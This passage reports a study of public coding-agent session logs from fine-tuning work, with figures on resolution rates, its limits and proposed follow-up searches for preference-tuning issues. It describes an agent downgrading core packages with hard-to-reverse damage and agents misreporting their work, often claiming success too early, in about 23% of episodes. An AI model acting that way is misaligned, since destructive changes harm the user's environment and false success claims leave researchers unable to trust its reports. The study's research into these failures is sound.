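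Session logs can record commands, error messages and failed repairs that a developer would leave out of a forum post. In one case, an agent downgraded core packages in a fine-tuning environment, and the damage was hard to reverse. In about 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, often by claiming success too early. A researcher would therefore need to check the output before accepting an agent's claim that a training run had worked.

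Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes. The outcome of the rest is unknown, because developers rarely return to confirm that something works. The cause was unclear in about 27% of episodes. The logs come from people who chose to make them public, so private and company projects are underrepresented. The study also leaves out cases in which a developer worked around the problem without saying so.

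The researchers suggest running this kind of analysis continuously. For preference tuning, a first step would be to search the sessions for TRL's DPO and reward-model trainers, then read the matches. If one session in a thousand concerned preference tuning, the whole collection would contain only about 20 such sessions, enough to find new examples but not to rank problems. A larger collection could help estimate how many users meet a fault without reporting it, if researchers looked for errors in the command output as well as complaints.
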